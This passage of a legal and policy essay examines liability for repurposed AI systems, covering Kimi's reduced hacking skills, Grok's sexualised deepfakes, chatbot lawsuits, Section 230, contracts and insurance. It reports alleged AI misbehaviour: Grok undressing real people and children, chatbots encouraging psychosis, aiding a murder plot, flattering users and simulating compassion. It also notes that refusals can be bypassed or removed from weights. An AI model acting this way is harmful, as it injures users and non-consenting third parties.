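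They also argue that the rule would help research, because people will stop volunteering their data if they expect it to reach insurers and employers. This argument is plausible, but they do not measure how many people would withdraw. A legislature would need that figure to weigh the gain in trust against the studies that a strict rule would prevent or delay. It would also have to decide how to treat a company that wants to turn publicly funded research into a medical product, since that use is commercial but close to what the patients hoped for.

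### Licences and terms of use

Developers already try to restrict what their models are used for by attaching a licence to a model's files or terms of use to an online service. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson, who teaches computer science and public policy at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, who teaches law at Stanford, doubt that American courts would enforce many of these restrictions.

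A licence permits something that the owner of the licensed work could otherwise forbid. A model owner's right to forbid would normally come from copyright, which protects human expression. But weights are numbers that a training process produces to perform a function, and no human writes a chatbot's replies. Henderson and Lemley conclude that copyright probably protects neither the weights nor the replies. If they are right, a person who ignores the licence does not infringe copyright.

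The developer could sue for breach of contract instead. But some American courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law leaves free to copy, because they think federal law settles the question. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, which would not include a competitor that trained a model on chatbot answers a user had posted online. Henderson and Lemley think laws against hacking and breaking digital locks are unlikely to help either.

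They also found that no developer had sued to stop a forbidden use or to collect money for one, although some had suspended accounts. The licence for Stable Diffusion, for example, forbids using it to harass or exploit people. Many people have used versions of it to make sexual images of real women, but the developer had not sued them. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, rather than a developer, sued the operators of websites that misused open models this way.

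The lack of lawsuits is weaker evidence than the argument about copyright. A company may see no benefit in suing an anonymous hobbyist with no money, even though, as Henderson and Lemley point out, large companies can afford lawyers. Their argument about contracts is also stronger against a ban on training a competing model on a chatbot's answers, which is largely a ban on copying, than against a hospital's promise not to use a model for diagnosis. That promise has little to do with copying, so a court might enforce it against the hospital.

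Henderson and Lemley see some benefit in these terms being weak. Companies that trained their models on other people's work also use the terms to stop competitors from doing the same to them, and broad bans can deter honest researchers. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses to forbid.

California has combined the two approaches. Its AI Transparency Act requires developers to include a licence term that customers must keep the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A developer that learns a customer has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The Act then requires the customer to stop using the system, whether or not a court would enforce the licence. Purpose limitation for models would have the same advantage, since a law can bind everyone who later receives a model, including people who never agreed to its licence.

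### Removing a skill during training

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model earlier in 2026 under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. For the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company changed the training to try to make the model less capable before anyone downloaded it.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is the same base model with much more training on top. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at breaking into software as this training went on. It traced the increase to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and compared the result with a version trained with both left in.

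The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux operating system. The model got the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The version without the cuts to its hacking skills succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the older K3's score as 33.3%.

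The cuts therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57-point increase, or about a sixth. They also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The higher failure rate might matter to an attacker who needs to break into one particular system, but much less to one who can choose among a hundred. Most of the skill evidently didn't come from the material Moonshot removed, and presumably came from learning to program well.

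Moonshot's stated aim was that an open release should not extend what the most capable AI systems can do in hacking, though it did not say it had made the model harmless. It says K3.1 Pro still trails closed models that have been publicly available for at least three months. A rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker who found K3.1 Pro inadequate could have used that instead. Moonshot also argues that defenders benefit, such as those who check old software that rarely gets a security review.

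This is a reasonable defence of one release, but it would be a poor rule for a whole industry. If developers are always allowed to release open models that are nearly as capable as the best closed ones, the models anyone can download will become more capable whenever the closed ones improve, and no developer will have to decide whether that level of capability is acceptable.

Removing data may work better for narrower knowledge than for knowledge of how software fails, which a programmer can learn without special texts. Few people could work out the details of a dangerous pathogen from general biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for fairly small language models. The models stayed largely ignorant of the subject even after considerable further training on it, and the filtering did not make them worse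 at unrelated tasks.

Developers more often leave the knowledge in the model and train it to refuse harmful requests. Henderson and Lemley report that researchers have repeatedly got past such refusals, and that people who have the model's weights can remove them, sometimes by accident while adapting the model for another purpose. Refusals also cannot stop a request that looks innocent, such as one for a fraudulent email that reads like an honest one. Henderson and Lemley also found that developers had not trained their models to follow all of the developers' terms of use. Some terms forbade using a model for professional advice, yet the models readily gave medical, legal and financial advice.

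### Bans by the sites that share models

Once a model's weights are public, the sites that host model files are the next place where a use can be stopped. Civitai, which once listed tens of thousands of add-ons for generating images of real people, banned them in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned files on Hugging Face, where users had reuploaded them.

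The ban probably still did some good, because fewer people will use a file that is harder to find. But the people who re-uploaded the files needed only one other site willing to host them. Pressure from payment companies also shows that some of the most effective controls belong to businesses that neither build nor host models. These businesses answer to their own customers and banks, and might also cut off something lawful and useful.

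Regulators have concentrated on limiting the spread of the pictures. In September 2026 Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Such measures can limit who sees a picture, but they do not stop anyone from making one at home.

### Grok

xAI had far more control over its chatbot Grok than Stable Diffusion's developer has over downloaded copies. It runs Grok on its own computers, and it also owns X, the social network where Grok posted its pictures. A new editing feature let users alter photographs of real people by typing a short request, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). On December 31, 2025, Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests to undress other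 people soared.

In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported for The New York Times that Grok's public account posted more than 4.4 million images from December 31 to January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used two AI models to examine 525,000 of the images, one to identify pictures of women and the other to classify them as sexual or not, and then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

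The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in all. This total is higher partly because it includes men and children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in all, though with so few in the sample the true number could easily be between 19,000 and 28,000.

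Both groups judged the finished pictures, and the Center's count included people in ordinary swimwear. Neither total therefore measures how many pictures were made from photographs of people who had not consented. The scale was still new. For comparison, Conger and colleagues note that the forum MrDeepFakes held 43,000 videos at the height of its popularity in 2023.

#### What xAI did

X first emphasised users' responsibility. A statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as other offenders. On January 8, X limited image creation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of pictures. About a week later, it said nobody could use Grok's account on X to make images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

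Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rules also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on January 15. Anyone with a picture's direct web address could also still view it after X had removed it from a post. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on Grok's platform.

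The first restriction shows that xAI could act quickly once it chose to. On the lower estimate, Grok had been posting an average of 200,000 sexualised pictures of women a day, so restricting it a few days earlier would have spared many people. The later restrictions were less effective because they covered one kind of clothing and one of several ways to reach the model. xAI could have applied them to the app and website too.

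#### What regulators and victims did

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. The blocks took effect much sooner than any investigation could finish, but they also stopped people from using Grok for ordinary purposes.

In Britain, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. According to its website, it opened its investigation into X in January and was still issuing updates in October. The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that this law should have helped to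 prevent the scandal, and asks whether Europe needs more rules or only needs to enforce the ones it has.

The EU has nevertheless added a ban on AI tools that digitally undress people. It took effect in the first week of December 2026, eleven months after the flood of such pictures.

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026 over sexualised images of her. xAI sued her in return, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any case in Texas. So a developer did try to enforce its terms in court, but it did so to limit where a woman who said its product had harmed her could sue.

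### Hosted models and released weights

When X restricted Grok, the change applied to everyone who used it there. A developer that has published its model's weights can offer a safer version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it, and they are the ones the developer most needs to reach. Constantin notes of Kimi that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. If Moonshot learned that criminals were using K3.1 Pro for something it had never considered, it could close their accounts on its own service but could do nothing about copies they had downloaded.

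Hosting also has drawbacks. Monitoring reduces users' privacy, and the company can change or withdraw a model that customers depend on. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers avoids both problems, and outside researchers can study the model without asking permission. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's hosted access would still allow some outside research, but the developer or the authority would decide who counts as a researcher.

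The difference also affects when each developer can be blamed. A company that hosts its model can be at fault for ignoring a use that appeared long after release, but one that publishes weights makes its last important decision on the day of release. It should therefore be judged mostly on which uses it could have expected that day, what it had tested and removed, and whether it had good reason to give up control.

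Courts can treat the release of a model as a choice that the developer has to justify. If they looked only at what each company could have done when the harm occurred, a developer could escape fault by publishing a dangerous model and so giving up control of it. xAI, for example, could have protected itself by publishing the weights of Grok's image editor in December 2025, which would have made the pictures much harder to stop.

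## Who pays for the harm at present

As far as public records show, people hurt by repurposed AI systems have mostly borne the loss themselves. A few families who sued over chatbots have settled on secret terms. The largest known payment has gone to copyright owners. As of early December 2026, the press does not seem to have reported any jury verdict against a chatbot developer over an injury to a user, or any appeals court ruling on such a claim.

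### The people who get hurt

In many of the lawsuits, the injured person is the user. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents people suing technology companies, describes two clients who say months of conversation with ChatGPT left them psychotic. Mariah Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Garrett Works wanted a reliable source of information. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor who says ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

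Some people never used the system that harmed them. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a claim that the chatbot helped a North Carolina woman plan to murder her husband. Women shown in fake nude pictures did not choose the image generator, nor do patients choose the program that writes their notes. These people never receive the developer's warnings and have not agreed to its terms.

These are allegations, and lawsuits are also a poor guide to who gets hurt most often. A lawyer who is paid only if the client wins will look for a death or serious injury, a full chat log and a rich defendant, so someone who overpaid her taxes on a chatbot's advice will rarely find one.

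Incident databases have broader coverage. The best known, the AI Incident Database, has collected reports of harm since 2020, mostly from the press. Its entries list the alleged developer, deployer and victims, but they have no standard field for compensation, so nobody can use them to calculate how often victims get paid.

Relying on the press also distorts the counts. Suppose newspapers report one in 20 suicides linked to chatbots but only one in 100,000 unfair rejections by hiring software. If there are 100 such suicides and a million unfair rejections, the database will contain 5 suicides and 10 rejections, a ratio of 1 to 2 instead of 1 to 10,000.

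Surveys can find victims whom news reports miss. In 2025 the child-protection nonprofit Thorn reported that about one in 17 of the Americans aged 13 to 20 it surveyed said someone had made a fake nude image of them. In a 2024 study by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues, 2.2% of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes. The figures cover different ages and countries, and both miss people who don't know that a deepfake of them exists.

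Ignorance is probably a bigger problem in hiring. Surveys have found that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools to hire, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. Few applicants have sued, and experts think this is partly because many never learn that software assessed them.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

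Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let Garcia's claims about the app's design go ahead. At that early stage a judge has to assume that the facts in the complaint are true, so Conway did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death. She wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output counted as speech. She also let Garcia pursue Google as an alleged component maker, because Garcia said Google had contributed to the underlying language model.

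Garcia's case ended before a jury could hear it. A court filing of January 7, 2026 disclosed an agreement with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, describes the agreements as "in principle". The court dismissed the case but gave both sides 90 days to finish the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

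MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits* reports that the parties did not disclose the terms. The families presumably received money, but a settlement is not an admission of fault, and other families cannot use an undisclosed amount as a reference in their own negotiations.

### What a bankrupt developer can pay

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes the company's chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

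The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy filing, since the company would have been in serious trouble without them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

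Character.AI owed more than $50 million when it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives the winning bids as just over $32 million for the platform and $20 million from Disney, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. A court was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

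In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company says it wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. If the court agrees, the new owner should be able to run the same chatbots without being liable for harm they caused before the sale. People with earlier claims normally have to be paid from the sale proceeds, and injured people usually rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. Suppose $30 million is left after those are paid and the remaining claims total $90 million. Each creditor would get a third of what they were owed, so a family with a $3 million claim would receive $1 million.

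Bot Mutiny found nothing in the court papers it reviewed about what would happen to the lawsuits. The public also does not know whether Character.AI had already paid the families who settled. Google can certainly pay, so a family that sued both companies is much safer than one that sued only Character.AI.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening platform and was rejected for all of them, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) traces the lawsuit.

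American law on job discrimination covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday discriminated on purpose, but let him pursue the claim that its software disadvantaged certain groups, whether or not anyone intended it. As she read the complaint, employers had handed part of the hiring decision to Workday, whose software recommended some applicants and rejected others. Chang argues that this reasoning would not cover a company that supplied only a database, with no scoring.

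In May 2025 Lin allowed a nationwide group of older applicants to join the age discrimination claim. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* stresses that this was a preliminary step, which Workday can ask her to revisit once both sides have gathered evidence. Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Many of these came from the same people, and the figure does not show how many were unfairly rejected.

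The age claim could still fail on a point of law. Workday argues, HR Dive reports, that the federal age law does not protect job applicants against unintended discrimination, and two federal appeals courts have agreed. According to Chang, Workday asked in March 2026 for permission to appeal the question before trial. He thinks the theory that Workday is an agent is safer, because it depends on the ordinary legal meaning of "agent" and does not need the government guidance on AI hiring that the Trump administration withdrew in 2025.

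Claims Journal reports that Lin let most of Mobley's newer claims proceed in June 2026. One claim is that the software treats gaps in a person's employment history as a sign of disability, much like the invented CV screener that marked people down for career breaks. Lin also held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools assess only qualifications and make no hiring decisions. After almost four years, no court has found that the software discriminates, and no applicant appears to have received damages.

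A smaller case did lead to a payment. SafeRent sold landlords a score based partly on applicants' credit histories. Tenants with housing vouchers argued that the score unfairly counted against Black and Hispanic applicants, even though vouchers covered most of the tenants' rent. In 2024 SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million, including legal fees, without admitting fault. Lenders had recorded most of that credit information to decide on loans, so this is a fairly clear example of a vendor paying over the use of data for a new purpose.

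### GEMA v. OpenAI

A court in Munich has decided whether a chatbot's operator or its user is responsible for what the chatbot writes. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT would reproduce much of the lyrics of nine German songs in reply to short, simple requests. OpenAI argued that the person who types the request produces the output and is responsible for it.

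In November 2025 the court held OpenAI responsible. It reasoned that OpenAI had chosen the training data and built and trained the model, while the users' requests were too simple to make the output their own. It upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. OpenAI could appeal, so the ruling was not final.

The same court ruled similarly in July 2026 against Suno, whose software generates music. It found that Suno's training, the model itself and its outputs all infringed copyright in the six songs at issue (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). Suno has to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026).

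These are the clearest findings so far against companies that run generative AI, but they are about copyright, and asking a chatbot for song lyrics is hardly a new use. The reasoning also depends on how little the user contributed. A man who uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude picture contributes much more and would probably share the responsibility.

Copyright owners have several advantages over other victims. They can compare the output with the original, they do not have to prove what caused an illness or a death, and organisations like GEMA sue on their behalf. The $1.5 billion settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic came to roughly $3,000 a book before legal fees. Nobody has published a comparable figure for a person who followed bad medical advice or lost a job because of a faulty score.

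### Section 230 and generated text

American internet companies have a defence that most other businesses lack. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. If a Facebook user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Facebook.

A service loses the immunity when it is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so it is hard to argue that someone else provided them. OpenAI could reply that a language model rearranges what other people wrote and that the user's request determines the subject. But search engines, which courts have protected, mostly show sentences that someone else wrote. During a 2023 Supreme Court argument about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil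 Gorsuch suggested, in a remark that is not binding, that AI-generated text would go beyond what the law protects.

Some cases fall in between. Character.AI's users write the descriptions of its characters, so a character's cruelty might come partly from another user's description. Civitai has a stronger case for immunity when it only hosts an add-on that a user trained and uploaded than when the add-on was trained with Civitai's own tools.

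The best-known cases do not establish that courts have rejected Section 230 immunity for chatbots, although Stan (2026) writes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that they have. Character.AI did not rely on the immunity when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's lawsuit. OpenAI did not rely on it in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case about a false statement by ChatGPT, which the company won on other grounds in 2025. OpenAI did list Section 230 among its defences in *Raine v. OpenAI*, but the court had not ruled on it by December. Developers' reluctance to use the defence suggests that they doubt it would succeed, but an appeals court could still accept it.

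### The eight states' lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states share lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical.

The states suing OpenAI mainly accuse it of calling ChatGPT safe when it was not. As evidence, they cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app and its unfulfilled promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) also reports the allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree too readily and simulate compassion so that people would trust it and keep talking. Iowa separately uses the Hugging Face attack to support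 a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company also said that no system can be perfect and that any policy should apply to the whole industry. Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September. No court has ruled on whether the states' allegations are true.

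A consumer protection case avoids some of the problems that a family faces when it sues over a death. A state can often win by proving that a company misled the public, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Section 230 also gives a company little protection against claims about its own advertising.

Any money the states win may not reach the people who were hurt. The states are seeking court orders, civil penalties and damages, and penalties normally go to the government. A similar campaign against Meta over children's safety has already brought in large sums, but reports of the amount differ widely. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, mentions an $18 billion settlement, while *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* credits the approach with winning $942 million. Florida's attorney general wants a law requiring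 companies to pay victims when their chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

### Contracts that limit what a developer pays

Most companies that adopt AI tools sign a contract that limits what they can recover from the vendor. TermScout, a company that rates contracts, reported in 2025 that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 38% capped the customer's. TermScout has an interest in the subject because it sells its ratings to businesses that negotiate contracts, but the pattern is common in software licences.

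A common cap on a vendor's liability is the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Suppose a clinic pays $60,000 a year for a note-taking tool, the tool wrongly adds a drug to a patient's record, and a court orders the clinic to pay her $2 million. Even if the vendor was mostly at fault, the clinic could recover at most $60,000 from it. The cap doesn't bind the patient, who never signed the contract, so she still gets her money if the clinic or its insurer can pay. The cap shifts the loss from the vendor, which knows most about the tool's errors, to the clinic.

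OpenAI's terms for individual users in 2025 capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous year, whichever was greater. For someone who had subscribed at $20 a month for the whole year, that was $240. Courts often refuse to enforce such a limit against a person who has suffered a serious physical injury, and a child can usually get out of a contract. But the limit can still discourage people from seeing a lawyer, even when a court would not enforce it.

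Since 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others have also offered to cover business customers whom a copyright owner sues over the output of the vendors' tools. These indemnities cover the kind of harm for which AI companies have already had to pay, but not harm to injured patients or rejected applicants. They generally require the customer to leave the safety filters on and follow the terms, so a customer who puts a tool to a new use that the terms forbid is likely to lose this protection.

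### Insurance

Most businesses bought their liability insurance before anyone considered whether it covered a chatbot's mistakes, and insurers have started to exclude such mistakes from coverage. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were asking regulators for permission to exclude losses from AI, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

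Insurers mainly fear that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at the same time. When one clinic makes a mistake, the other clinics' premiums can cover it. If 5,000 clinics use the same model and it starts producing false drug doses after an update, the premiums will not cover the claims.

A few insurers do cover poor performance by AI systems. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the company Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. This cover suits a hospital that uses a tool for the task on which the insurer tested it, but it is much less useful if the hospital has found a new task for the tool, since nobody measured how well it should perform there.

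Even the largest developers may have too little insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, although one of its sources thought the figure was much lower. If $300 million were divided among the 33 coordinated lawsuits pending in California by December 2026, each would receive about $9 million, with nothing set aside for the states. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money for claims. OpenAI could probably pay a large judgment, but a small developer whose insurer has excluded AI might have no money to pay one.

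### Comparison with the four views

None of the main views of responsibility describes what happens now, though each has at least a partial example.

| View | Who would pay | Closest example so far |
|---|---|---|
| The adopter is responsible | The organisation or person that chose the use | Air Canada had to pay a customer C$812 in 2024 after its website's chatbot misled him about a refund |
| The developer is responsible for foreseeable uses | The company that trained or supplied the system | The Character.AI settlements, with no finding of fault |
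| Responsibility divides along the supply chain | Each company for its part | Google's settlement alongside Character.AI |
| Nobody can fairly be blamed | A fund or insurer | None for AI in general |

Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal dismissed the argument. But the airline was using an ordinary customer-service tool for its usual purpose. When the adopter is also the victim, as the pastor was, holding the adopter responsible leaves the victim to bear the loss.

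The developer view has more support in pending lawsuits than in decided ones. If the families suing OpenAI win, American law could move much closer to that view within a year or two, though a few defeats could move it back. Under the supply-chain view, the cap in the clinic's contract is a problem because it would let the vendor avoid paying most of its share. The proposal for a fund has the least support in current practice.

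Victims currently bear several losses under any of these arrangements. If an anonymous account posts a fake nude picture of a woman, she can ask the website to remove it, and a US law passed in 2025 gives the site 48 hours to do so, but this does not compensate her for therapy or lost work. A job applicant whom a program wrongly ranked last loses wages without knowing there was anything to claim. A patient with an invented sentence in her record may get the wrong treatment years later, when nobody remembers which software wrote the note. People who sue may wait years, and meanwhile they, their health insurers and the public pay the bills.
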